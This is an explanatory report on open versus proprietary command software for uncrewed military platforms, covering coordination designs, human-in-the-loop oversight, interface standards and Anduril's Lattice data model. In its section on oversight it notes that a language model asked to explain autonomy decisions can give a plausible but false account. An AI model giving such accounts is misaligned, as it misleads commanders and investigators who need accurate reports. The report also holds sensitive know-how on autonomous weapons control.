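# Open and proprietary command systems for autonomous military platforms

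## What these command systems do and what makes one open

A command system is the software and networks that military commanders use to see the situation, assign tasks and direct their forces. Armed forces have used such systems for decades to direct ships, ground units and crewed aircraft. They are now buying versions that also direct uncrewed aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles. Some of these platforms are remotely controlled, and others act autonomously for much of a mission.

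Staffing is a large part of the demand for these systems. A strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The crew includes a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, a payload engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. For larger aircraft, *Swarm Robotics*, a 2020 study by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, cites a figure of up to 168 people to keep one Predator, an American surveillance and strike drone, in the air for 24 hours. No armed force could run hundreds of platforms at those ratios, so software has to take over much of the flying, watching and coordinating.

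Command software comes in two broad designs. In an open architecture, the main parts connect through published interfaces, so different suppliers can provide or replace those parts. An interface is the place where two parts connect, together with the rules for what passes between them. In a proprietary system, one company controls the key interfaces, code or data formats. Most real systems combine elements of both.

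### One search, twelve platforms

In an invented example, a frigate, a patrol aircraft and a helicopter have orders to search a stretch of sea for a boat that may be laying mines. They direct twelve uncrewed platforms from four makers. Maker A built six small aircraft with cameras, Maker B three boats with radar, Maker C two underwater vehicles with sonar, and Maker D one larger, armed aircraft. The force has to identify any suspicious contact and, if it is the minelayer, ask the commander on the frigate for permission to strike.

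Vehicle control is the lowest level of the system. On one of Maker B's boats, this software runs the engine, holds the heading and keeps the boat from capsizing. Errors in it can destroy the boat or hurt someone, so designers have good reason to keep it separate from other software. The U.S. Navy's *Naval Modular Open System Approach Guidebook* (2025) suggests putting safety-critical functions together in their own module, partly so that engineers do not have to retest them whenever they upgrade a less critical part.

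Next, mission autonomy takes a task such as "search this box" and works out the boat's track, its turns and where to look twice. People used to steering vehicles have to adjust to assigning tasks instead. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a group of 103 tiny drones released from an aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each one. The drones chose their own paths in flight, so, according to UNIDIR, the planners had to learn to ask for a box of airspace instead.

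Communications connect the platforms to one another and to the crewed units. Data must flow both ways, because a commander cannot control the platforms without hearing back from them. Maker C's underwater vehicles are harder to connect than the rest of the force, because links under water are poor and sometimes impossible.

The data layer sits above the radio links and stores and shares the information that the other programs rely on. It receives both a camera sighting from Maker A's aircraft and a radar track from Maker B's boat. The orchestration layer then combines them into a single contact, sends the nearest camera aircraft for a closer look, keeps the others out of its way and moves Maker D's armed aircraft within range. The operator's display, at the top, shows all this to the officers on the frigate and sends the commander's answer back down.

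In practice, the boundaries are less clear. CSIS complains that every drone manufacturer ships its own orchestration software, which coordinates only that manufacturer's drones. An officer on the frigate could have to copy positions by hand between four displays.

### Who coordinates, and what happens when the link fails

The layers do not determine where coordination happens. In *Commanding the Swarm*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2015) ranked the possibilities from more to less centralised, and UNIDIR's list is close to his. Most of these possibilities fit one of three structures.

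A central controller receives reports from every platform, works out a plan and gives each platform its own task. In the search, this could be a computer on the frigate. Because it has all the data, it can reach a good plan quickly, but it needs enough bandwidth to bring the data in and send the orders out. If jamming cuts the frigate off, the twelve platforms get no new orders. Each then does whatever its maker programmed for a lost link, perhaps circling, going home or finishing its last task, and the four makers may well have chosen differently. According to CSIS, most uncrewed platforms in use today need a continuous link even to navigate, and without it they fall out of the sky or drift off course.

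Designers can also plan for the loss of the controller. For cases where the controller is one of the robots, UNIDIR describes succession rules under which the platform with the lowest tail number, or the one flying highest, takes over. The successor needs the software to lead. In a mixed force, the other makers' platforms must also accept its orders, so a succession rule is of little use unless all four makers have built to the same interface.

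A hierarchy puts local leaders between the top controller and the platforms. The patrol aircraft might lead Maker A's six aircraft and Maker D's armed one, while the helicopter leads the boats and the frigate keeps direct control of the underwater vehicles. If the frigate loses contact with the patrol aircraft, those seven platforms carry on under the patrol aircraft's command. If an enemy shoots down the patrol aircraft, only those seven lose their leader. Orders take longer to pass down as the groups grow, and UNIDIR reports that the arrangement suits small groups best.

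Platforms can also coordinate among themselves. The frigate broadcasts one task to the whole group, and the platforms divide the work, often by a vote or an auction. When a radar contact appears, each of Maker A's aircraft might bid its flying time and remaining fuel, and the best bid gets the job. These exchanges need little bandwidth. In some designs the platforms exchange no messages, and each one watches its neighbours and adjusts to them, so a jammer has no direct signal to block. Losing any one platform doesn't stop the group, and if jamming splits it in two, each half can keep working, though both may then send an aircraft to the same contact.

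The drawback is that operators cannot always predict which specific actions such a group will take. Engineers can make it somewhat more predictable by giving each platform a fixed library of behaviours from which the operator chooses, but the group then copes badly with situations that nobody programmed for.

How much of this existed by mid-2025 depends on the definition. *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* (Bates and Quick, 2025) reported no evidence of true drone swarming anywhere. It does not count one person operating a hundred drones, or a group following a leader, because both have a single point of failure. Bates runs a start-up that licenses software for distributed coordination, so the article is partly a sales pitch, but the distinction is still useful for assessing products advertised as swarms.

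A force can switch between structures. Scharre's preferred design uses bandwidth when it is available and moves decisions to the platforms when it is not. But under any structure, if only the commander on the frigate may approve a strike, nobody can approve one while the link to the frigate is down, even if the platforms keep searching through an hour of jamming.

### What "open" covers

*Enabling Open Architecture in Military Systems* (2025), a study based on published documents and interviews with nineteen specialists, found no commonly accepted definition of open architecture. It suggests asking for whom a system is open, in which parts, and in how much detail. Much of the confusion arises because "open" refers to several properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

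When people call a command system open, they usually mean that its interfaces are published. The Navy guidebook calls for each interface to be specified at three levels: the physical connection, the protocol for exchanging signals, and the content of the messages.

Shared data formats cover the content of messages, and they can fail even when everything else works. Suppose Maker B's boats report the minelayer's bearing measured from the bow, but the frigate's software reads it as measured from true north. Every message arrives intact, but the frigate shows the minelayer in the wrong place. The guidebook therefore recommends data models that specify units and coordinate frames as well as the layout of each message.

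Open source means that outsiders can read the program and, under its licence, change and reuse it. The Navy guidebook lists open source among the meanings of "open" that are unrelated to its approach. That approach uses "gray boxes", modules whose functions, behaviour and interfaces the buyer knows, but whose inner workings remain the supplier's secret. The guidebook gives the example of a light bulb. Anyone can make a bulb that fits the standard socket and lights up at 120 volts, and because the standard doesn't specify a filament, manufacturers were free to switch to LEDs.

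An open architecture can consist entirely of closed programs. Many systems combine proprietary and open-source components, and *Issues in Development and Maintenance of Open Architecture Software Systems* (Scacchi and Alspaugh, 2017) examines the problems that arise when their licences differ. The older Pentagon definition quoted in Hammond's *Open Architecture vs Open Source in Defence Systems* requires modular design, widely supported standards at the key interfaces, and tests to verify that those interfaces are open, but it does not require access to source code.

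Data rights are the buyer's legal rights to use, change and share the technical data and software it has paid for. A navy may hold a complete description of Maker D's interface but have no right to share it with Maker A. Data rights matter most where a single company designed the interface. The Navy guidebook tells programme offices in that position to obtain enough data, with enough rights, to hold a fair competition for later upgrades.

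The last question is who governs changes to a standard. A standard may belong to a government agency, a consortium, a group of nations or an independent body, and the owner decides who may read it and who may help revise it. Some communities let outsiders read the documents but not join the discussion. The Navy considers an interface open only if the relevant community can obtain it, interested parties can shape it through a consensus process, and there is a way to test conformance. According to the guidebook, a supplier that only publishes its own interface does not meet these criteria, because probably no other supplier will be able to compete using it.

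Many products meet only part of that strict test. Suppose the frigate runs one company's orchestration software, and the company keeps the code secret but publishes the API (the documented set of requests that other programs can make to the software). All four makers can connect their platforms without the code. The company can still change the API next year, charge for access to it, or leave out functions a rival would need. The product is open in the first of these properties, possibly in the second, and in none of the others.

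The US Army's new command system is another kind of mixed case. The Army divides it into four layers, for transport, data, integration and applications. In June 2026, as Breaking Defense reported in *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*, the Army chose company-owned products from Anduril and Palantir for the common data layer, under a ten-year licensing agreement worth up to $20 billion. The Army therefore sets the boundaries between the layers, while companies own the products in the data layer. How open the system is will depend on the terms on which other suppliers can connect to that layer.

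### What it takes to oversee such a system

Human oversight means being able to see what a system is doing, anticipate what it will do, intervene in time, and reconstruct afterwards what happened. Most of this list comes from research on automation. *How to make automated systems team players* argues that designers must build in observability and directability from the beginning, and it counts knowing what the automation will do next as part of observability. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines the "controllability" of an AI system more narrowly, as the ability to monitor its operation and outcomes and to take corrective action, which leaves out anticipation. The memorandum addresses reconstruction elsewhere, by including analysis in its definition of incident response. CSIS calls for systematic analysis after every mission, with tools that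 trace how a model reached a decision.

Each ability can fail while the others still work. An officer on the frigate may see Maker D's aircraft turn west but not know where it will go next. Or the officer may know what the aircraft is about to do but be unable to stop it, because the order takes longer to arrive than the weapon takes to release. After a mistaken strike, investigators may find that the four makers' logs use four different clocks and that one log is in a format only its maker can read.

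Debates about weapons usually describe human control in terms of a loop. A human in the loop selects the target or approves the attack before the weapon can engage. A human on the loop can "monitor and halt" an engagement that the weapon carries out by itself, in the wording of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). If a person has neither role, the human is out of the loop and the weapon is fully autonomous. In the search, Maker D's aircraft waits for the commander's approval if the commander is in the loop, but if the commander is on the loop, it attacks unless the commander says no.

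These terms describe how a force operates a weapon at least as much as what the weapon can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in 2026, describes a drone that its maker markets as having an operator on the loop, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each engagement. The level of operator control can differ between missions, and rules on human judgement may determine it.

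If jamming cuts the link to an armed aircraft with a human in the loop, the aircraft gets no approval and does not fire. With a human on the loop, the commander can no longer veto an attack, and unless the software is set to stop when it loses contact, the weapon becomes fully autonomous while nobody can monitor it. Militaries still have a reason to want that capability. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 edition of the primer notes the belief that autonomous weapons would allow operations where communications are poor or absent.

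Being in the loop can also give a person less control than the term suggests. The nearest official category, the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, includes weapons that attack a specific group of targets chosen by an operator. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a tank formation scatters before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the original approval still covers each tank. A commander who approves a strike on three boats sailing together would face the same question if the boats separated.

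### What each design promises

The first argument for open architecture concerns forces like the one in the search. RUSI's *Swarming Software's Defence Industrial Implications*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence think tank, argues that combining platforms across air, sea and land, and across allied forces, favours common interfaces. It also argues that manufacturers of civilian goods could switch to making drones in a crisis if they had access to the standards their products must meet. According to the Navy guidebook, a buyer can replace one module without disturbing the rest, hold a competition for each, and let small firms bid for the parts they are good at. Supporters also expect lower costs over a system's life. *Enabling Open Architecture in Military Systems* cites a 2014 European Defence Agency estimate of 10 to 25 per cent savings for land vehicles, though the agency did not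 fully explain its method. The same study acknowledges that standards are slow to agree, that much of the expense comes early, and that the customer becomes responsible for making the parts work together.

RUSI grants advocates of proprietary systems that a closed system can optimise performance within a single family of platforms, and that companies already sell fairly mature software which forces could put into use quickly. Governments often lack the engineers to integrate complex systems, and research budgets are the easiest part of defence spending to cut. A company that sells to many countries has its own reasons to keep investing. RUSI therefore doubts that governments should pay to duplicate such software just to own the intellectual property. It would prefer that they require a modular design and regularly reopen the contract to competitors.

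CSIS disagrees about ownership. It wants private firms to build the orchestration layer and the US military to own it, so that no chief executive's decision can affect a capability CSIS compares to the nuclear arsenal. Its underlying concern is vendor lock-in, which means depending on one supplier because switching would take too much money or time, or sacrifice too much capability. In a related provision, the White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend.

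Either kind of system could be easier to oversee. A company that controls every layer can build one display and one log, all on the same clock, while a navy that controls the interfaces can put its own recorder and stop command at each one, regardless of who built the parts it connects.

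## Published standards: how control is divided at open interfaces

A published standard divides a command system into parts and specifies what passes between them. Where it divides the system determines which parts a rival supplier can replace and where the navy can insert its own recorders and stop commands.

### NATO's model: one control station for many aircraft

Early military drones typically came with a control station that worked with no other aircraft. NATO tackled this with STANAG 4586, a standardisation agreement that splits the station into a common part and a part specific to each aircraft. The third edition dates from 2012, and SAI Global's catalogue entry, *STANAG 4586* (2017), lists a 2017 edition as current.

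The common part is the core control system, which plans missions and runs the operator's displays for any compliant aircraft. The other part is the vehicle-specific module, which normally comes from the aircraft's maker and translates between the core system's standard messages and the aircraft's private format. The boundary between the two is the data link interface. A second boundary, the command and control interface, connects the core system to headquarters through NATO's existing message formats. The agreement also sets requirements for the operator's display.

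Outbound messages on the data link interface set routes, heights and speeds, and point the sensors. Inbound messages report position, equipment status and faults. The third edition has messages for cameras, imaging radar, communications relays and "stores", a category that includes weapons. NATO planned to add other payloads as it defined them.

Not every unit needs full control of an aircraft, so the agreement defines five levels of interoperability:

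1. The unit receives sensor data indirectly, through someone else's station.
2. It receives sensor data directly from the aircraft.
3. It controls the payload, such as a camera.
4. It controls the aircraft in flight, except for launch and recovery.
5. It also controls launch and recovery.

In the search for the minelayer, a headquarters ashore might have level 1 for one of Maker A's camera aircraft, and the helicopter might have level 2. The patrol aircraft could have level 3 and point the camera, while the frigate has level 4 and flies the camera aircraft. The team that launched the camera aircraft and must recover it needs level 5.

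Under this arrangement, Maker A can keep secret everything behind the vehicle-specific module. That was reasonable when the aircraft mostly followed routes that people had planned at the station. But if the software that decides how to search is on board the aircraft, it is on the maker's side of the boundary, and the navy cannot replace it without the maker's cooperation. The US Air Force has therefore added a boundary inside the aircraft.

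### A-GRA: separating the mission from the flying

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a government-owned template for autonomy software. The Air Force uses it for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. According to *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* (Mobility Engineering Technology), a consortium that includes the Air Force developed A-GRA's interfaces and reference code, and a development kit for software companies. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) reported that the Air Force released the architecture to the public on 28 July 2026.

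A-GRA's main boundary separates what the Air Force calls flight autonomy from mission autonomy. Flight autonomy, which the aircraft's maker builds, corresponds to the vehicle control layer in the search example. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the service's fighter programmes, described it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* as the parts closely tied to flight-critical and safety-critical software, "the basic things that make sure that the aircraft flies and it's safe". Mission autonomy, which another company may build, handles tactics and mission-level decisions. When a person orders a take-off, the mission autonomy acts as the pilot and directs the flight software to take off.

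In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* slides (2025), the air vehicle company supplies the flight autonomy and integrates the mission autonomy into the vehicle. A navy that bought Maker D's aircraft and a rival's mission software would therefore still depend on Maker D for integration, and would want the contract to set a price for it.

The Air Force's public summaries describe the boundary by function, and those functions imply most of what must pass across it. Maker D's mission autonomy must be able to request a destination, height, speed or holding pattern. It needs to receive the aircraft's position, speed, fuel and faults, and a reply to each request. It also needs access to the sensors and weapons. General Atomics builds one of the two jets in the programme's first round and has flown it with autonomy software from Collins Aerospace. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government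 Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a page on the Air Force's portal for open standards, says that flight validated the exchange of data between the software and the aircraft's mission systems.

The flight software keeps control of the faster movements. Mission software may send a command for a left turn, but the flight software sets how far each control surface moves and corrects it many times a second.

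This division allows the mission software to change without a fresh review of the flight software. Before an aircraft flies, an airworthiness authority examines evidence that its flight software is safe, and a change to that software can reopen the examination. If the flight software stays the same and still rejects any request that would stall or overstress the aircraft, much of the old evidence remains valid. Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* describes this use of A-GRA, in which the Air Force marks the portions of the architecture that are flight-certified and largely unchanged so that developers can add to them without endangering the certification.

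That reasoning holds only if the flight software checks every request and has a safe fallback for when the mission software crashes or stops communicating. The two also need enough separation that a runaway mission program cannot use up the processor time or memory the flight software needs. In its 2025 slides, the Air Force promises "strong isolation" of this kind in the Agile Mission Suite, a companion architecture for sensors and onboard processing.

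It is less certain how much review the split saves. The 2025 slides claim only that A-GRA "minimizes" the airworthiness effects of new capability. The later public release, Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, promised rapid updates "without impacting airworthiness". The earlier wording is more plausible because mission software also affects safety. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit is working out how to use the new jets, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the first questions for the mission software were whether it could fly, stay in its assigned space and avoid other aircraft. If new mission software turns Maker D's aircraft into the helicopter's path, the unchanged flight software may not block the turn, because the aircraft is capable of flying it.

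An update could also leave the flight certification intact and still make Maker D's aircraft more likely to mistake a fishing boat for the minelayer, because airworthiness has little to do with identifying targets. A navy that wants to use A-GRA's fast update cycle on armed aircraft therefore needs a second review that checks how the mission software behaves and keeps pace with the updates. Aircrew who work with the updated software may also need retraining. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, expects the service to learn over time how changes in mission autonomy affect the aircraft and the training of the pilots who direct them.

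Some companies reject the split itself. Skydio, an American drone maker, sells its aircraft and autonomy as one product, and told Inside Unmanned Systems in *The Autonomy Stack* that it optimises perception, planning and control together. That position suits Skydio's business, just as praising A-GRA in the same article suits Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, which sell mission autonomy for other companies' aircraft. The split still has a real engineering drawback, because a small aircraft dodging a ship's mast benefits if its planner can use raw camera data and motor response directly, and a standard interface may offer only a slower or simplified version of both. This objection probably matters more for Maker A's camera aircraft close to the frigate than for Maker D's larger aircraft high above the sea.

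### Other standards in use

The UCS (Unmanned Systems Control Segment) architecture divides control station software into smaller units than NATO did. These units are called services, and each is a function that one program offers to others, such as planning a route or reporting the weather. Ernst (2016) counted more than 200 of them in *Open Architecture*, a set of US Navy slides. The engineering society SAE International manages the architecture, and its *AIR6514 UxS Control Segment (UCS) Architecture* (2016) specifies the interfaces, messages and data model for all the services. The data model defines how a program should interpret a value such as a vehicle's position, and includes any conversion needed between systems. This addresses the mix-up over bearings described earlier.

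Ernst also offers some evidence that services can move between systems. When the Navy built a common control station from UCS software, it changed or added about 6,900 lines out of 606,000. But the component that handles STANAG 4586 accounts for four-fifths of the total, and the line counts for most of the other components are estimates because the Navy did not have their source code.

The Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI) covers mission-level communication between machines. It began as an Air Force effort for uncrewed aircraft and built on the work on STANAG 4586, according to Tokar's *A Comparison of Avionics Open System Architectures*. Open Arsenal (2026) describes version 2.5, released in January 2026, as covering air, land, sea, space and cyberspace. The standard contains message definitions, patterns for how programs exchange messages, and rules for designing new ones. Open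 Arsenal's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)* lists autonomy among the kinds of architecture that build on UCI, so UCI and A-GRA are complementary. UCI supplies a vocabulary for tasks and reports, and A-GRA specifies what each part of an aircraft does with them.

The US Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA) does roughly for vessels what A-GRA does for aircraft. It defines onboard services, such as manoeuvre, awareness of the surroundings and sensor control, so that one company's autonomy software can direct another company's vessel. It draws on UCS, which the Navy had extended to surface and undersea craft by 2016. For Maker C's underwater vehicles, the onboard interfaces matter more than the interface with the frigate, because the vehicles may spend hours out of contact.

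MAVLink, which originated in hobby and commercial drones, is a free protocol for short messages between an autopilot and a ground station or onboard computer. The two main open-source autopilot projects, ArduPilot and PX4, both use it. It standardizes the interface to the autopilot, and the software above that interface can change substantially. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), a language model interpreted a person's instructions and decided the order of the steps in a task, while a small computer on the drone relayed MAVLink messages to a conventional autopilot. The autopilot's control loops ran on board, independently of the model. The model failed most often when it had to decide the order of the steps itself and check that each had finished, a problem that an open interface to the autopilot does not solve.

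European and British work is spread over several projects. PYRAMID, the British defence ministry's reference architecture for mission software in aircraft, divides the software into components by subject and leaves each programme to decide much of how they connect. The European Component Oriented Architecture (ECOA), a largely British and French effort, specifies how software components exchange data and requests. Its published schemas include one for the behaviour of an interface and another for sending its messages over UDP, a common network protocol. Britain also has SAPIENT, an interface for networks of sensors, from the defence laboratory Dstl. On the front page of its *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (2023), Dstl places the document under an open government licence and asks outsiders to give up their rights in any changes they propose, so that it can use them freely. European makers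 of combat drones are also taking steps to integrate mission autonomy, according to Shephard Media's *AI mission-autonomy software integration and partnerships see progress across CCA efforts*.

The US Air Force has found the sheer number of open standards to be a problem. *A Systematic Approach to Digital Transformation* (Louden, 2024), an Air Force briefing, describes more than twenty years of work on dozens of them by programme offices and consortia that had little contact with one another. The service is trying to settle which standards apply at which boundary through government reference architectures such as A-GRA.

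### One order, from the frigate to the aircraft and back

Suppose the force uses UCI between its command systems and divides control aboard Maker D's armed aircraft according to A-GRA. One of Maker B's boats picks up a radar contact, and an officer on the frigate wants the aircraft to circle eight kilometres west of the contact, watch it and hold fire.

The officer selects the contact on the display and marks the position. The display software turns this into a task and passes it to the orchestration layer. The task includes an identifying number, the contact's track number, a position, a time limit and a ban on weapon release.

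The orchestration layer checks who controls the armed aircraft. The patrol aircraft currently does, so the frigate requests control, the patrol aircraft's crew agrees, and the armed aircraft confirms its new controller. In NATO's terms, the frigate now has level 4. The task goes out only after this handover, as a mission-level message over the data link. If the frigate and the armed aircraft encode UCI messages differently, a gateway has to convert them.

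The onboard mission autonomy plans a route that stays clear of the helicopter. It sends requests to the flight software to fly to a point and circle there with a radius of one kilometre, and to the camera to follow the contact. The flight software calculates that, at the requested speed, the circle would need a steeper bank than it allows, and rejects the request. The mission autonomy then requests a radius of two kilometres, which the flight software accepts.

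The reports travel back by the same path. The flight software sends position, speed and fuel to the mission autonomy, which adds the task status and the camera's track of the contact and sends it all to the frigate. The orchestration layer merges the camera track with the radar track from Maker B's boat, and the display shows the aircraft on station.

Under STANAG 4586 alone, more of the work would happen on the frigate. The core control system would help the operator plan the route, and Maker D's vehicle-specific module would translate it for the aircraft. The refusal might then come from the module or the autopilot, and the operator would probably have to redraw the circle by hand. Under A-GRA, the aircraft enlarges the circle itself. The officer may notice the change but not know why it happened, unless someone decided in advance that such changes should trigger a message.

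### Which oversight functions the standards carry

The hold-fire order depends on limits to authority. STANAG 4586 is strong on limiting who may control an aircraft or its payload. A station requests a certain level of control, and the vehicle's side grants or refuses it, so two stations should not end up steering the same aircraft. But these levels do not settle what the aircraft may do by itself between orders. A ban on weapon release can be sent as a field in a message, but it works only if Maker D's mission autonomy obeys it. A buyer who doesn't want to rely on that can put an independent check between the decision and the weapon. The *Agentic Harness* project has such a check, a monitor that admits or refuses each command, but the monitor is part of that system, not of MAVLink.

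A "stop" command can mean several things. STANAG 4586 and MAVLink both provide for flight termination, which deliberately ends the flight and usually destroys the aircraft. An officer who sees the armed aircraft begin an attack run on a fishing boat more likely wants it to break off and keep flying. That order needs its own message, mission software that acts on it at any stage of an attack, and a working link. STANAG 4586 lets operators load contingency routes in advance in case the link fails, and MAVLink autopilots have their own lost-link settings, but someone still has to make these choices compatible across all twelve platforms.

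Handover is the best covered of these functions. NATO defines it as transferring control of an aircraft from one controlling authority to another, and its levels identify what control is being transferred. They also allow a partial handover, in which the patrol aircraft keeps control of the camera and the frigate takes over the flying. The agreement does not specify whether the frigate's officers know what instructions the patrol aircraft has already given the armed aircraft, or which of them remain in force after the handover.

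The standards provide little detail about why a system acted as it did. MAVLink answers a command with a code that distinguishes, for example, a command the autopilot denies from one it does not support. UMAA provides slightly more detail by attaching a coded reason to changes in a command's status, so an operator can tell a cancelled command from one that timed out. An operator could learn from such codes why the circle was refused, but not why the mission autonomy picked one boat out of three as the likely minelayer. Jensen would like to debrief the software after each flight by asking a language model what the autonomy did and why, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this capability is still in development. The model's explanations would also need checking against recorded data, since a language model can give a plausible but false account of how a decision was made.

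Whether a report can include a confidence level depends on the kind of standard. SAPIENT was made for sensors that classify what they detect, so its reports can include both an object's class and a confidence level for that classification. That would help the commander on the frigate, provided that 80 per cent from Maker A's cameras means about the same as 80 per cent from Maker B's radar. A message format cannot ensure that the two match, and only tests against known objects would show whether they do.

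The standards provide some of what logging needs. STANAG 4586's reference documents include the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in step, and a NATO standard for data storage. With synchronised clocks and a recorder on the data link interface, an investigator could establish who ordered what, and when, but the recorder would not capture the inner workings of the mission autonomy. One possible design in the Air Force's 2025 slides places a "black-box" subsystem inside an open government architecture. Under that design, the supplier alone decides what the subsystem records about its own operation, unless the contract requires more.

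The Air Force's public summaries of A-GRA are about portability, competition and airworthiness, and mention none of these six functions. A buyer should look for each in the detailed interface definitions and write the missing ones into the contract, with a test for each.

### Why two compliant products can fail to work together

STANAG 4586 states that compliance "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability", because the agreement covers neither the operators' skills nor the concept of operations, meaning the agreed way of using the aircraft. Levels 3 to 5 depend on a unit being allowed to control someone else's aircraft. Even perfect messages are not enough if the frigate's country forbids foreign crews to steer its armed aircraft, or if nobody on the patrol aircraft has trained on that type.

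A more technical cause of incompatibility is that parts of the standards are optional. Nations agree to implement STANAG 4586 "in whole or in part". UCI likewise lets each programme adopt only the messages it needs, so a simple camera aircraft doesn't have to carry code for weapons. But if the frigate's software orders a search by sending an area, and Maker A has implemented only the messages for routes, the aircraft cannot carry out the order even though both products follow the standard.

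UCI also leaves the encoding and transport unspecified so that programmes can adopt newer technology. Two UCI products may therefore use the same message definitions but be unable to exchange messages until someone builds a gateway between them. Someone must then own, test and update that gateway. Products built to different versions of UCI may also be incompatible, because Open Arsenal promises backward compatibility only "where possible".

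Private extensions are harder to spot. MAVLink lets projects define their own sets of messages, known as dialects, for functions that the common set lacks. Maker A might put its best search pattern in a private message, and an operator who relies on that pattern would lose it if the navy bought a rival's aircraft. Tokar points out that a product can also add behaviour that the standard does not guarantee, even within the standard interface. Testing may not expose this, since another program can depend on the extra behaviour for years without anyone noticing.

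Some terms also have more than one meaning. NATO's glossary distinguishes an aircraft's height above the surface beneath it (absolute altitude) from its height above mean sea level (true altitude). Over open water the two are nearly the same. But an aircraft ordered to fly at 200 metres over an island with a 250-metre hill would clear the summit if its software used absolute altitude and hit the hill if it used true altitude. MAVLink has a real example in its heartbeat, the message that each vehicle sends about once a second. One field gives the flight mode as a number, and each autopilot project decides what the numbers mean. In ArduPilot's multicopter software, 4 is a mode in which the aircraft takes directions from a computer, while in its fixed-wing software, 4 is an acrobatic mode. A ground station must identify which software it is connected to before it can interpret the number.

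Part of the remedy is to be stricter about the word "compliant". Tokar distinguishes it from "conforming", which in the computing standard POSIX means that a product implements every required part. Tokar writes that some vendors claimed POSIX compliance after implementing a subset, and that compliance "has no formal definition and means whatever the vendor wants it to mean". FACE, an aircraft software standard run by an industry and government consortium, has a formal certification process that lets a third party confirm which products conform. In about 2016, Tokar was less sure that UCI had adequate rules for verifying compliance, though the standard has changed a good deal since then.

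A more detailed template would also help. Louden's briefing describes three stages. A reference architecture sets the requirements and shows where the standards meet, an objective architecture turns these into a common template, and companies then propose solutions that follow the template. Companies that start from the same reference architecture can still make different choices on every point it leaves open. If the frigate's navy published a template stating which messages are mandatory, how to encode them and which altitude to use, Makers A to D would have fewer chances to diverge. They would also have less freedom, because they would have to ask the navy before trying anything new.

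### What a specification cannot prove about performance

A specification can require Maker D's aircraft to report its position, but engineers still have to measure whether the report arrives in time when twelve platforms are sending video over a jammed radio link. They also have to measure how well the aircraft finds boats, how often it raises false alarms and how it behaves when two instructions conflict. These results depend on the programs on either side of the interface and on the conditions at sea.

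Claims about speed also need care because they describe different jobs. Open Arsenal's page on A-GRA says that autonomy software can move between platforms "in hours rather than months". Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that integrating the company's software with a new aircraft takes weeks. Colonel John Dayton of the Air Force reported that replacing an operator interface once took four months and now takes under five hours, in the laboratory (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). These figures may all be right, since reloading software on an aircraft that already supports it is much easier than fitting it to a new one. None of them includes the time needed to find out whether the new combination performs well in combat.

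By February 2026, mission software from two companies had begun flight tests on two airframes, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. Jensen said that A-GRA sets a baseline for the two programs, but that they are neither the same nor completely equal. Two airframes and two programs make four combinations, and the number grows with every new supplier. The standard makes each combination cheaper to assemble, but the Air Force still has to test each one to learn how well it performs.

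## Company-owned command platforms: what is exposed and what is kept closed

Companies also publish interfaces to their own command platforms. Unlike with A-GRA or UCI, the company decides where the interface is, what passes through it and when it changes.

The main commercial products do different jobs, so a navy could sensibly buy several of them. Lattice, from the American defence company Anduril, shares data and tasks among sensors, platforms and operators. In the search for the minelayer, it would cover most of the data and orchestration layers. The Maven Smart System, from the American software company Palantir, combines data for headquarters and helps staff choose targets and assign weapons to them. Shield AI's Hivemind is mission autonomy software that runs aboard the aircraft. Auterion sells software for small drones. The Danish company Systematic sells SitaWare, which gives headquarters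 and field units a shared map.

### How Lattice represents the search

Everything on a Lattice operator's map is an entity. Anduril's *Entities overview* compares an entity to a bag of components that developers mix as needed. Every entity has an identifier, a flag showing whether it is live and the name of the program that created it, and most have an expiry time. Assets are platforms and sensors that the force or a partner controls. Tracks are what those sensors detect, and geo-entities are shapes on the map, such as a search area.

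Suppose Maker B wants its boats to appear on the frigate's display. Its engineers write a program, which Anduril calls an integration, that publishes each boat as an asset with a position, a nationality and the label "friendly". When a boat's radar finds a contact, the integration publishes a track. The track may have a position but no identity yet, so the other programs have to handle incomplete tracks.

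A shared data model of this kind prevents some of the errors that occur when compliant products interpret the same data differently. Lattice, for example, has separate fields for height above the ground and height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so programs are less likely to confuse the two. But the data model can't guarantee that the values make sense. Anduril's sample record for a submarine gives a height of 2,994 metres, which is obviously placeholder data but fits the format.

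Developers also have to choose expiry times carefully, because Lattice deletes an entity when it expires. Anduril's sample aircraft track expires after five minutes. If Maker C's underwater vehicles surfaced once an hour and used the same setting, their sonar contacts would be missing from the frigate's map for most of that hour. Lattice also notifies other programs of an update only when the source's timestamp changes, so they may miss a correction that carries the old timestamp.

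Each task has its own record. When an officer orders one of Maker A's aircraft to investigate the contact, the record holds a description, the detailed parameters, a version number, and the names of whoever created the task and whoever last changed it. The aircraft's software then reports progress and any errors, and closes the task as a success or a failure. According to Anduril's *Tasks overview*, the recipient can be a robot, a group, a software service or a person. Each recipient lists the kinds of task it can accept, and Anduril tells developers to work out that list with their Anduril representative.

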